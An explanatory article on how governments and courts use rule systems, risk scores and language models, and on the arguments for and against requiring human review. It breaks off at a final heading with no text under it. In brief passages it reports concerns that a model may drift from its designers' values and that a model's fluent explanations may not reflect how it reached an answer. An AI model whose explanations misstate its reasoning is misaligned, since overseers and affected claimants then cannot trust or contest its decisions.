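# Government use of AI in public services, courts and lawmaking, and when a human should review it

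## How governments, courts and legislatures use AI

Public bodies use software to pay benefits, look for fraud, estimate whether a defendant will return to court, translate documents and sort public comments on proposed policies. Some of this software follows rules that programmers wrote years ago, and some runs on the same kind of language model as ChatGPT. Sometimes the software makes the decision, and a letter goes out before any official has looked at the case. In other uses, an official receives a score, a summary or a draft and then decides.

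People disagree about when human review should be required. *Human review* here means that a person with the authority, information and time to change the result considers the case, so an official who signs two hundred refusals in a morning has not reviewed them.

### Three kinds of tool

The word "AI" covers software that works in very different ways, and researchers are often careless about which they mean. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 widely cited papers and found that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they had studied could support. Its typology has five classes, but three are enough to discuss human review: fixed rules, risk scores and large language models.

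With *fixed rules*, a programmer writes the rule in code, such as "if the recipient has passed the age limit, stop the payment". Kela, the Finnish agency that pays most of the country's social benefits, awards child benefit and maternity grants this way with no human input. It automates a decision only where the facts are "completely indisputable", and it uses no machine learning to do so. The same facts always give the same answer, and a person with access to the code can trace how it was reached. But as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, thousands of intersecting rules can be more than anyone can hold in mind.

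A *risk score* is a number or category that estimates how likely some outcome is. A statistical program uses past cases with known outcomes to calculate how much weight each feature of a case should carry, so nobody writes the rule by hand. It then applies those weights to new cases. For example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores messages from people on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those of working age. They write to their case managers through an online journal, and some messages suggest that the writer may come to harm. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the software searches each message for certain words and phrases and multiplies them by their weights to calculate the probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the message turns red on the case manager's screen. DWP fitted the weights to 53,635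 messages that staff had flagged as urgent and a random sample of about 5.35 million others. The tool now runs on around 2 million messages a month.

Judges in many American courts see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a broadly similar score from a model fitted to old welfare records, which rates families from 1 to 20 for risk of abuse or neglect. An expert can read how much weight the Allegheny model gives each factor. Even experts cannot follow the logic of more complex models, such as neural networks, so an auditor has to test them by entering cases and examining the results.

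A *large language model*, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a model trained on text that answers questions and drafts documents. A company trains it for general use, and a government agency then tells it in ordinary language what to do. In Britain, ministries often invite public comment before they settle a policy or a bill, and the replies can run to many thousands of pages. The government's tool Consult sorts and categorises them using OpenAI's model GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. Some lawmakers have also used language models to draft bills. Language models affect courts even where judges don't use AI. The legal scholar Janina Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that they have drastically increased the workload of many courts and tribunals.

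Agencies are also trying large language models on casework. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested one on case notes from a large Canadian child-welfare agency, which was concerned that it stayed involved with some families for too long. The model could identify notes relevant to a family's agreed goals, but it missed changes in a case's direction that require a social worker's judgement to recognise. Staff would have most liked help with these. Although this was a research trial and not a working system, it suggests a plausible division of labour in which the model finds relevant notes and social workers judge how a case is changing.

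Language models pose particular problems for reviewers because the agency did not train the model and usually cannot inspect how the company trained it. A model will also explain its answer fluently if asked, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the explanation need not match whatever produced the answer. Estonia is now adding a language model to Bürokratt, a government chatbot that began with hand-coded rules, so that it can fetch information from several public databases by itself. Systems that take such steps are known as agents, and their reviewers have to check a chain of actions as well as the final answer.

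### How widely public bodies use them

The fullest count of government AI uses comes from the United States, where federal agencies must report theirs every year. The 2025 inventory, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) completed in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase over 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% increase, because it uses a higher 2024 total, and attributes some of the growth to clearer reporting instructions. About half the uses, 1,818, were deployed or being piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

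Many of these uses are office work. The Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, listed 17 uses that support service delivery and benefits processing. Agencies across the government labelled 445 uses (about 12%) "high-impact", including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Agencies must report on testing, monitoring and appeals for uses with this label. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information.

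The label also depends on a definition that changed in 2025. In 2024 agencies had to identify tools that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. In 2025 they had to identify tools whose output is "the principal basis" for the outcome. Brookings could match a little over 1,000 uses across the two years. Agencies had downgraded 32 of them, more than half on the ground that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. A score that an official merely consults can therefore lose the label, no matter how often the official follows it.

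The totals have other limits. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and the inventory doesn't cover courts or Congress. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial products in bulk because listing every instance would be impractical. An entry also gives little indication of scale, because a tool that reads millions of messages counts once, as does one that a single office uses to summarise its meetings.

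Canada is at an earlier stage. The federal government announced its first register of AI uses in November 2025 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Medicine Hat News (2025) reported that it had more than 400 entries, including early research projects. A second version is due by the end of 2026 (Government of Canada, *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, 2026).

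A register of AI can also miss the software that decides the most cases. The tools that Kela describes in connection with its AI register include a chatbot, a translation tool and Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and none of them grants or refuses a benefit. The fixed rules that do are on a separate list because Kela does not count them as AI, but their use may grow. Quinn (2026), in *Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive*, a site of translated Finnish news bulletins, reports that about 20% of Kela's decision-making was automated in February 2026 and that a new system costing almost €600 million is expected to raise the share to about 80%. Both percentages are secondhand, and the increase to 80% is still only planned.

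### The path of a claim

Suppose a student in Finland applies to Kela for financial aid. If she has a question before applying, a chatbot matches it to an answer that Kela's specialists wrote in advance. She fills in the application online and uploads her documents. Software identifies each document's type, converts it to the right format and turns it the right way up. If a document is in a foreign language, staff may use machine translation, and a person checks every such translation before anyone uses it in a decision. A translation used this way is *decision support*, meaning software output, such as a score, a summary or a draft, that an official may use in deciding.

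If the facts are clear and the award matches what she applied for, the software then issues the decision and the payments follow. This is an *automated decision*, one that takes effect without an official having considered the case. Finnish law defines the term similarly. The state employment service explains in Työmarkkinatori's *Instructions and support* that, under Section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act, a decision is automated if no natural person has reviewed and approved it. An authority may automate a decision if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does.

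If her claim calls for judgement, a benefit specialist reviews it and grants or refuses the aid. Human review before a decision takes effect is called *prior review*.

Kela automatically denies social assistance, the Finnish benefit of last resort, when an applicant has sent no bank statements and nothing else in the case prevents automation. Quinn gives social assistance as the example of a discretionary benefit, which the law does not allow Kela to automate fully. The automatic denials are compatible with that limit if a missing document is a plain fact that requires no judgment. It seems debatable whether that is always true, since people sometimes have reasons for not providing a bank statement.

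Britain also uses a risk score to help choose which benefit requests an employee reviews. People who have claimed Universal Credit and cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these in 2024/25. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent, and the riskiest go to an employee who approves or declines them before any money is paid. The employee does not see the score and is not told which requests the model selected and which came from a control group. By DWP's own comparison, the model is about three times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraud risk.

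DWP is less clear about who decides the rest. It states that a human makes all payment decisions, but it also compares the delay to high-risk requests with requests that are "approved automatically". DWP's *Personal information charter* is more careful. It says the department does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment, but does use "automated processing in some decision making". Perhaps ordinary rules approve a request that the model has not flagged, but DWP has withheld the design of the system, so outsiders cannot tell. An automatic approval is still an automated decision, as an automatic refusal would be, even if people who receive the money are unlikely to complain.

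If the decision was automated, the Finnish student now learns this from her notice, along with where to find out more and how to appeal. British claimants should get similar information. Andrew Western, a DWP minister, told Parliament in January 2026 that people learn when a decision about them was automated and how to ask for a human to review it (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

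An *appeal* is human review after a decision takes effect, usually at the affected person's request. The student has 37 days to appeal. Kela's *How to appeal a decision* describes how the agency first reviews the case again and corrects the decision itself if it accepts everything she asks for. Otherwise the case goes to the Social Security Appeal Board, which is free, and she can appeal the board's decision to the Insurance Court.

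If the student later earns more than the annual limit, Kela's system generates a proposal to recover some of the aid, which can happen long after the first payment. The proposed decision becomes final unless she asks for a review, so if she doesn't open her post, a person may never look at it.

### Wrong flags, missed cases and base rates

A risk score can produce two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a case wrongly flagged, such as an honest claimant marked as a suspected fraudster. A *false negative* is a case wrongly passed, such as a fraudulent claim marked as sound. Lowering the threshold for flagging cases reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

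According to DWP's figures for 2024, 84.7% of the messages that the journal-message tool flagged as urgent were not urgent (false positives). The tool also missed 20.3% of the urgent messages (false negatives).

The tool may not be broken even though about 85 in 100 of its flags are wrong, because that figure depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the predicted outcome is in the whole group being scored. DWP has not published the true base rate, so this example assumes that 1% of messages are urgent. Among 100,000 messages, 1,000 would then be urgent, and the tool would catch 797 of them. For those 797 to make up 15.3% of all flags, the tool must flag about 5,209 messages, about 4,412 of them wrongly. Those false flags are fewer than 5% of the 99,000 ordinary messages, but they still outnumber the correct flags because ordinary messages are so much more common than urgent ones.

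In general, if b is the base rate, r the share of real cases that the tool catches and f the share of ordinary cases that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If the same tool is used on a group with a base rate of 10%, and r and f stay the same, about two thirds of the flags are right. This dependence on the base rate is also why overall accuracy can mislead. In the 1% example, the tool classifies about 95.4% of messages correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

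The harm from a false positive depends on what happens after the flag. Here, a case manager reads a message sooner than necessary, and staff still review the unflagged messages. If a fraud score performed the same way and each flag stopped a payment, 85 of every 100 people cut off would have done nothing wrong. The natural remedy is to have a caseworker check each flag first, but agencies would need to test whether caseworkers actually correct fraud scores.

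One reason for doubt is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even a diligent official with a long queue has little reason to reopen a file when the scores have usually seemed sensible. Conversely, staff may stop taking real alarms seriously after hundreds of false ones. To guard against the reviewer's own bias, DWP hides the score from the employee who reviews an advance. This works only for tools that choose which cases to look at, because an official has to read a summary or a draft to use it.

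### One mistake, many cases

If a benefits officer misunderstands how holiday pay counts as income, her claimants get the wrong amount but her colleagues' claimants do not, and sooner or later somebody notices that two people in the same position have received different sums. When the same misunderstanding is written into software, every claimant with holiday pay gets the wrong amount, in every office, every month, until someone changes the program. There are no correct payments to compare with, and the results are so consistent that they look like policy.

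Errors of this kind can occur without sophisticated technology. Rystrøm and colleagues cite legal research on the eligibility systems that Florida, Texas and California have used for public benefits. Failures in those systems typically came from wrongly coded rules rather than from statistics. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised wrongful benefit debts, is the best-known example of one faulty method applied to many people. A rule can also do harm when it works exactly as written. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women who have taken maternity leave even though the rule doesn't mention sex.

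Risk scores also repeat their mistakes, which are harder to find because no single line of code contains them. DWP trained its message tool on flags from staff who had looked only at messages containing particular key words. DWP acknowledges that some urgent messages without those words were therefore recorded as ordinary. As a result, the tool may fail to flag a claimant each time she writes if she describes her crisis in unusual terms. Language models are less consistent, since the same question can get different answers on different days. But many offices may use the same company's product. Government Executive counted 102 uses in the American inventory that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot.

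Repetition also has an advantage, because correcting a program fixes the error everywhere it is used, whereas retraining an officer corrects only that officer. If the agency has kept good records, it can also find everyone the old version affected. But someone first has to recognise that the error is a general one. A reviewer who takes cases one at a time corrects a single wrong figure and moves on, while the program keeps producing the same error for everyone else.

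## The case for requiring a human decision

Agencies can correct software that wrongly refuses people, and in time it may make fewer mistakes than officials do. People who favour human decisions disagree about whether a person should still decide if that happens.

The strong version of this view holds that a person must make some decisions however accurate the machine is. For example, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, would keep certain areas of judgement for people even if machines became "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense", meaning they produced better results by every measure. The moderate version allows a machine to advise but requires a named official to decide.

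Most governments and judiciaries say they support something like the moderate version. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) criticises human oversight but calls it a centrepiece of efforts around the world to regulate these tools. European data protection law includes a right to a human decision, but Huq (2020), who is sceptical of the idea, points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely.

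Few governments apply the moderate version to every decision. Kela, for example, awards child benefit automatically. In practice, the moderate version covers decisions that call for judgement, and much of the disagreement is about which decisions those are.

People also hold the moderate version for different reasons. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges but It Can't Replace Them Yet*, the former federal judge Katherine Forrest worries that a model may drift from the values its designers intended. Worries of this kind weaken as machines improve, so the "yet" in the title is important, but the view that somebody must answer for each decision doesn't depend on how good the machines are.

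One way to test an argument for requiring a human decision is to ask whether it would still hold if the machine were perfectly accurate. What counts as accurate depends on the decision. An accurate decision on a child benefit claim pays what the law prescribes, while an accurate bail score predicts who will return to court. Even a bail score that was never wrong would not settle whether the state may jail someone for something she has not yet done.

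### Individual justice

Suppose two defendants are the same age, face the same charge and have each missed one court date. One was in hospital that day and the other had left the state. A risk score that uses only age, charge and missed dates would treat them identically.

The computer scientist Reuben Binns discusses what is missing here in two papers, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020) and *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022). The argument is roughly this:

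1. The state owes each person a decision on the merits of her own case.
2. A statistical model gives her the same result as everybody else with the same recorded features.
3. So a model alone cannot give her what the state owes her, and only a person who considers her case can.

Binns takes the first premise from legal philosophy, where it is called individual justice, and observes that arguments for human judgement often rely on it implicitly. He claims that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice.

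Adding hospital stays to the data would help the first defendant, but the model would then treat her like every other defendant who had been in hospital. More data would make that group smaller but never reduce it to one person. Computer scientists call a model "individually fair" if it gives similar people similar results, but Binns argues that this is a special case of fairness between groups. Geddes (2022) similarly argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms in courts get their authority from facts about populations, which is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

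*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) presented members of the public with a range of algorithmic decisions. Some thought it unfair for an algorithm to make any important decision from past data, but participants as a whole were conflicted.

Judges generalise too. A judge who refuses bail because people with long records tend to abscond is also judging the defendant by how similar people behave. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees, which are short sequences of questions about a case, can accurately model judges' bail decisions from a few cues. If judges use only those cues, the defendant who was in hospital may be little better off with a judge. But the finding doesn't prove that they do. A judge may read each file in full, find nothing unusual in most, and decide those cases by the usual cues. The few decisions the tree gets wrong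 might be the ones where she found something unusual.

If the machine were perfectly accurate, the argument would seem to fail for child benefit, because the state owes the claimant only the amount the law sets. The argument is stronger for punishment. Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that fairer and more accurate predictions would not make predictive punishment acceptable. She relies on negative retributivism, the theory that the state may never punish people more than they deserve. What other people with similar records later did does not affect what this defendant deserves.

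But this is an objection to any prediction in sentencing, and it applies equally to a human judge who adds two years because the defendant seems likely to reoffend. It also has little force in bail decisions, where the law already requires officials to make predictions.

### Rules that misfire

A more practical argument is that nobody can write a rule in advance that fits every case, but software applies the rule anyway. A person must therefore be able to see when the rule gives an absurd result and have the discretion to depart from it.

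South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with no income. Regulations of April 2022 made applications online-only and often treated the result of automated checks as final. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for somebody else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Some of the people refused may have had an income, but those who didn't could appeal only online. In January 2025 the High Court struck down the regulations that authorised the bank and database checks, and the government appealed.

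A clerk could have asked what the deposit was for, but she would also have needed the authority to disregard it. Otherwise, the same rule would have required her to refuse the same applicants.

In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) offers a way to tell which decisions need someone with that authority. Software fixes the outcome for each set of facts in advance, so it suits policies where consistency matters more than fitting the particular case. Citron argues that an agency should not automate a decision if the law says an official "may" do something, or if it uses vague terms that require the official to weigh conflicting aims. The same applies to policies that let people plead extenuating circumstances the software cannot anticipate.

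Discretion also makes it easier for an official's prejudices to affect her decisions. Citron responds that software can list the factors she should consider and require her to record her reasons and the weight she gave each factor.

A harder objection is that the argument doesn't require a human decision in every case. It might be enough for a person to be able to override the software. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* gives errors in the data and unusual facts as reasons to keep that power. Someone then has to notice which cases are unusual, and applicants can often do this themselves if they can reach a person who will listen.

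A machine that applied the deposit rule perfectly would be no improvement, because it would refuse everyone who had borrowed money. Human discretion would still be needed unless the machine could also identify when to make an exception to a rule.

### Chief Justice Roberts on judging

U.S. Chief Justice John Roberts applies a similar argument to courts in the *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*. Many tennis tournaments have replaced line judges with optical technology, and Roberts sees no room for discretion in those calls because the ball either hit the line or did not. But he argues that legal questions often have grey areas that require human judgement.

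Roberts once compared judges to baseball umpires who call balls and strikes. Vladeck considers the comparison misguided, and in *The Chief Justice's Year-End Report ... From 2003* he suggests that Roberts's passage on grey areas may finally abandon it. If judges only called balls and strikes, it would be hard to explain why a sufficiently good machine could not do their job.

Roberts's reasons vary in strength. One concerns sentencing, where a defendant may speak to the judge before hearing the sentence. Roberts thinks much can depend on a shaking hand or "a fleeting break in eye contact", because the judge uses such signs to measure the defendant's sincerity. This reason would no longer hold if a machine measured sincerity better than a judge does. Roberts offers no evidence that judges read the signs correctly, and says only that most people trust humans more than machines to do it.

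Roberts also cites studies of a "human-AI fairness gap", the public's perception that human rulings are fairer than a machine's. He says the studies show this "at least at present". Public trust is a good reason for courts to move slowly, but public opinion could change.

Roberts makes a stronger point about appeal courts, which often have to decide how the law should develop in new areas. He argues that AI relies largely on existing information, which "can inform but not make such decisions". That is a claim about the technology of 2023, and human judges also learn from existing cases. A better reason is that an open legal question may have no correct answer. In that case accuracy cannot settle it, so someone has to choose, and it matters who has the authority to do so.

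### Policy hidden in code

Citron's main concern is with procedure. The American Constitution generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away their liberty or property. This is known as *due process*. Agencies don't hold a hearing for everyone whom a general policy affects, but the public can usually comment on the policy first. Citron argues that software can deprive people of both protections. Her argument about hearings can be put like this:

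1. Notice and a hearing protect people only if they can find out which facts and which rule produced the decision.
2. Programmers often change a policy when they translate it into code, where the public cannot see the change, and some systems keep no record of the rules they applied.
3. So people whom such a system refuses cannot effectively contest the refusal.

Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004. It made hundreds of thousands of errors on food stamps, welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Citron attributes many of them to programmers who mistranslated hundreds of rules into code. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5%.

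The software also prompted caseworkers to record whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", though no state or federal policy required them to ask this. Someone who lost her food stamps could not tell whether a caseworker had recorded false information or a programmer had in effect written a new rule.

A hearing may not help a person challenging an automated decision, because hearing officers may also be prone to automation bias. An expert could examine the code, but that is expensive. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its probable benefit and the person's interest.

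Citron's criticism of the test is that a court looking at one case at a time counts the whole cost of examining the software but only a tiny part of the benefit. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an expert costs $50,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding an error in a claim worth $2,000. The expected benefit to the claimant is $200, so a court would refuse. But if the same error affects 10,000 claimants, correcting it is worth $20 million, and a one-in-ten chance of that is worth $2 million.

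None of this shows that a person has to make the original decision, and Citron doesn't claim it does. She wants systems to keep audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each step, and she wants vendors to publish their code. She also wants agencies to train hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain how far they relied on the software. With these safeguards, an automated refusal might be easier to contest than an unexplained one from a caseworker.

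Audit trails work best for fixed rules. A neural network has no list of rules to record, so Citron's argument supports requiring a human decision more strongly when an agency uses a neural network.

If a machine were perfectly accurate, a hearing would have no errors to correct, but claimants would still need some way to know the machine was accurate, and hearings are one way people discover a system's mistakes. Claimants would also still deserve an explanation, though it is hard to see why a person would have to write it.

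### Judges who could be judged

The argument from role reversal doesn't depend on machines making mistakes. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue along these lines:

1. In a democracy, judgement should be a form of self-rule, so the people who judge should be open to judgement themselves.
2. A machine cannot stand trial or serve a sentence.
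3. So a machine should not judge people, however good its judgements are.

Their model is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts someone today could be a defendant next year, which encourages the thought "there but for the grace of God go I". They joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

The argument has no premise about accuracy, so if it works at all, it applies even to a perfectly accurate machine. Its weakness is that the roles are not always reversible in practice. Jurors come from the same public as the defendant, but a judge who sets bail that a poor defendant cannot pay is unlikely ever to be in that position. Similarly, a well-paid official who refuses a benefit may never need to claim it. The argument therefore seems much stronger for juries than for most decisions that governments now automate.

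In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that role reversal is necessary when humans judge, but argues that it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if one such end is to stop people from imposing burdens they would never bear, it might be enough that everyone who votes on an AI judge's rules also has to live under them.

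Defenders of role reversal could answer that voting on a rule is very different from looking at a defendant and realising you could be in her place. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez think role reversal makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

Even if the argument about mercy is right, mercy only ever makes an outcome less harsh. A legal system could let a machine set the sentence and give a person the power to shorten it, as presidents and governors already do when they commute sentences. The need for mercy would not be a reason for a person to review decisions in the defendant's favour, or a decision by software to award someone child benefit.

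## The case for letting machines decide more

People who want machines to decide more argue that many officials are slow and expensive, and that the outcome can depend on which official receives the case. They also argue that requiring a human decision does not help claimants if a machine would do better. People who favour that requirement tend to imagine a careful official with time to read the file.

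### The luck of the draw

The outcome of many American asylum cases depends most on which official a clerk randomly assigns to them. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Since these applicants came from the same country and applied in the same court, differences between their cases are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

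Gaps like this still exist. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) covers about six years of decisions and reports that one San Francisco judge granted 4.8% of asylum applications while another granted 97.1%. This is weaker evidence than the Miami comparison because it combines applicants of different nationalities. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) notes that a judge's rate also depends on factors such as how many applicants are detained or have no lawyer.

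Decisions on disability benefits show a similar pattern. The Social Security Administration (SSA) employs judges to hear appeals from people whose claims it has refused, and normally assigns cases to them in rotation. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) examined the 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases in fiscal year 2023. On average they allowed 57% of claims, but individual rates ran from 6% to 95%. One judge who allowed 91% worked in the same office as one who allowed 21%.

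The inspector general did not conclude that the judges with extreme rates were wrong. For most of them, SSA's Appeals Council agreed with more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed. But the council checks only that a decision has substantial evidence behind it and no legal error or abuse of discretion, so opposite decisions on the same file could both pass.

Huq notes that differences between federal judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, after the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion in 2005 by making sentencing guidelines advisory. Judges previously had to follow the guidelines, which work like a very simple algorithm. Huq doubts that judges were using their new discretion to tailor sentences to individuals in ways the guidelines had not allowed.

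Software can be much more consistent than people. In experiments that the legal scholar Eric Posner described in a 2026 lecture, language models applied legal rules more uniformly than human judges did. But the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* reports that Posner also said law students apply rules rigidly, and asked whether we would want them to be judges.

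### Months of waiting

In the year to July 2026, people waited an average of 8.4 months for a Social Security disability hearing, up from 7.9 months a year earlier, according to Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Statistics Trends*, which tabulates Social Security Administration data. The number of active judges fell from 1,123 to 1,000. Judges approved 57.6% of the claims they decided, so most claimants who got a decision had waited for benefits that a judge then awarded. Immigration cases take years, and just over 600 judges have millions of them to decide, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*.

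Delay can also weaken the checks on human decisions. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Social Security Administration cut back two of its five quality reviews of judges' decisions in 2016 because it had moved staff to help decide claims faster.

Having a machine decide a case in seconds saves little time if most of the delay comes from other steps. Some disability files contain thousands of medical records, which someone still has to obtain. Similarly, Schneier argues in *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* that bargaining over a bill takes much longer than drafting it. The argument that machines reduce delay is therefore most convincing when an agency already has the facts and the case is waiting for someone to look at it.

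### Real officials, not ideal ones

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese thinks American law already has room for a highly automated government. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), he argues that machine learning, used well, might serve administrative law's two core values, expert decisions and democratic accountability, better than the present system does. An algorithm's predictions may be more accurate than an official's. An agency also has to define the software's goals precisely, whereas an official can quietly pursue her own.

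*Mathews v. Eldridge*, which requires courts to weigh the burden of extra procedure against its benefit, seems to fit this argument. If software made fewer mistakes than caseworkers and cost less, it would be hard to show under that test alone that claimants were entitled to have a caseworker decide their claims.

The argument depends on comparing algorithms with human caseworkers. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) describe human decision-making as a kind of algorithm too, one that suffers from fatigue, poor memory and racial prejudice. They ask which kind works better, and don't require either to be perfect. Suppose a fraud score wrongly flags 8 in every 100 honest claimants, and caseworkers working alone would wrongly suspect 12. Scrapping the score because of its errors would then harm four more honest claimants in every 100.

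Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automation can change the decision itself, because software relies too much on what can be counted. A disability judge might ask how much pain a claimant is in, while software might count her hospital visits. That count measures something different and disadvantages anyone who cannot afford a doctor. Even if judges assess pain badly, it doesn't follow that counting hospital visits is a good substitute.

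Coglianese and Lai do set conditions for letting software decide. The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022) says an agency should be able to state its goal precisely, have relevant and up-to-date data, and check that the software improves on the status quo. An agency can only check for improvement if it knows how often its own officials are wrong.

Coglianese also warns that an automated state might show less empathy, but cautions against overstating how much officials show now. Agencies must still provide any appeal hearings that existing law requires. The worry about empathy is a reason to have a person conduct those hearings, although the argument from accuracy doesn't require it.

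### Appeals that add errors

Huq goes further and doubts that people should have a right to a human decision at all. His argument covers decisions that governments make in large numbers and have plenty of past data on, such as those about welfare and bail, but not most trials. He thinks machines are unsuitable where there is nothing measurable to predict or where the decision involves a moral judgement.

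Some people defend a right to a human decision on the grounds of dignity. Huq answers that a welfare applicant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger assess her failings, and might prefer a machine that doesn't judge her.

The case of Catherine Taylor is harder for Huq. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that the story is troubling, but argues that we should count all the errors a system makes, including those that human reviewers add. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades their children deserved. If reviewers give in to some of them, appeals could make the grades less accurate overall.

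Whether human review reduces errors can depend on how accurate the reviewer is. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and that 30 of the people wrongly refused appeal, along with 200 of those rightly refused. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time corrects 24 mistakes but wrongly reverses 40 sound refusals, so the total number of errors rises from 50 to 66. If she is right 90% of the time, she corrects 27 mistakes and adds 20, so the total falls to 43.

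This treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Leaving an eligible person without income seems considerably worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify. If it is at least twice as bad, the appeals are worthwhile even with the weaker reviewer. Huq replies that wrong payments have victims too, because the money could have gone to someone in need. That is true where a fixed budget runs out, as with housing assistance, but less true for a benefit the state pays to everyone who qualifies.

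Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual performance standards. It must also respect privacy, equality and due process, though Huq leaves the details for later work. The right entitles a person to a sound system, not to a correct result in her own case. Someone in Taylor's position could demand an audit that might help thousands of people, but she might still have nowhere to live if the system passed.

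Huq accepts that individual appeals, alongside audits, may help uncover faults in a system. This seems a stronger reason to keep appeals than he allows, because an auditor who has never heard from a wrongly refused claimant may not know what to look for.

### A blind test for judges

Courts decide many questions whose answers nobody can check against a later outcome. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a way to test a machine on these. An AI program and, say, ten ordinary judges each write opinions in the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing which are the machine's. The machine passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do.

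The program could write the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result and then choose the result whose opinion is strongest. Volokh doesn't mind if the opinion fails to describe how the program reached its answer, because human judges often cannot say with confidence why they reached theirs. Findings of fact need a separate test, using recorded testimony where the organisers know who was lying.

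Volokh defends persuasion as a measure of justice, although people can be persuaded of things that are false. He argues that retired judges have decades of practice at resisting manipulation, and that it makes little sense to agree with an AI judge's decisions and still call it a bad judge. But an opinion can persuade by leaving out a witness whose testimony undercuts it, so the panel would need to read the case files as well. Volokh concedes that when an opinion predicts the effects of a new legal rule, passing the test may only show that the AI and the panel make the same mistakes.

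Volokh would introduce such judges gradually. A program would first draft opinions for human judges, and if they almost never had to revise its drafts, it could begin to decide cases itself. Volokh compares this to a law firm that stops checking an associate's work once she becomes a partner. Because of automation bias, judges may leave drafts unrevised without having checked them, so the blind test is better evidence than this trial period. Private arbitration could adopt AI judges before the courts do, and the American Arbitration Association has since developed an AI-driven arbitration platform.

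Of the three scholars, Volokh leaves the least room for appeals to a human. He suggests that appeals might become unnecessary, since much the same program would decide them, or that a program of a different design could handle them. People would still choose and test the programs, and criminal defendants might keep the option of a human jury.

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a country where a language model applies laws written by people. The model also gives advisory opinions, so people can ask whether a plan is legal before carrying it out. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who believe judges should follow the words of a law, have to welcome this system.

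### Decisions without an answer key

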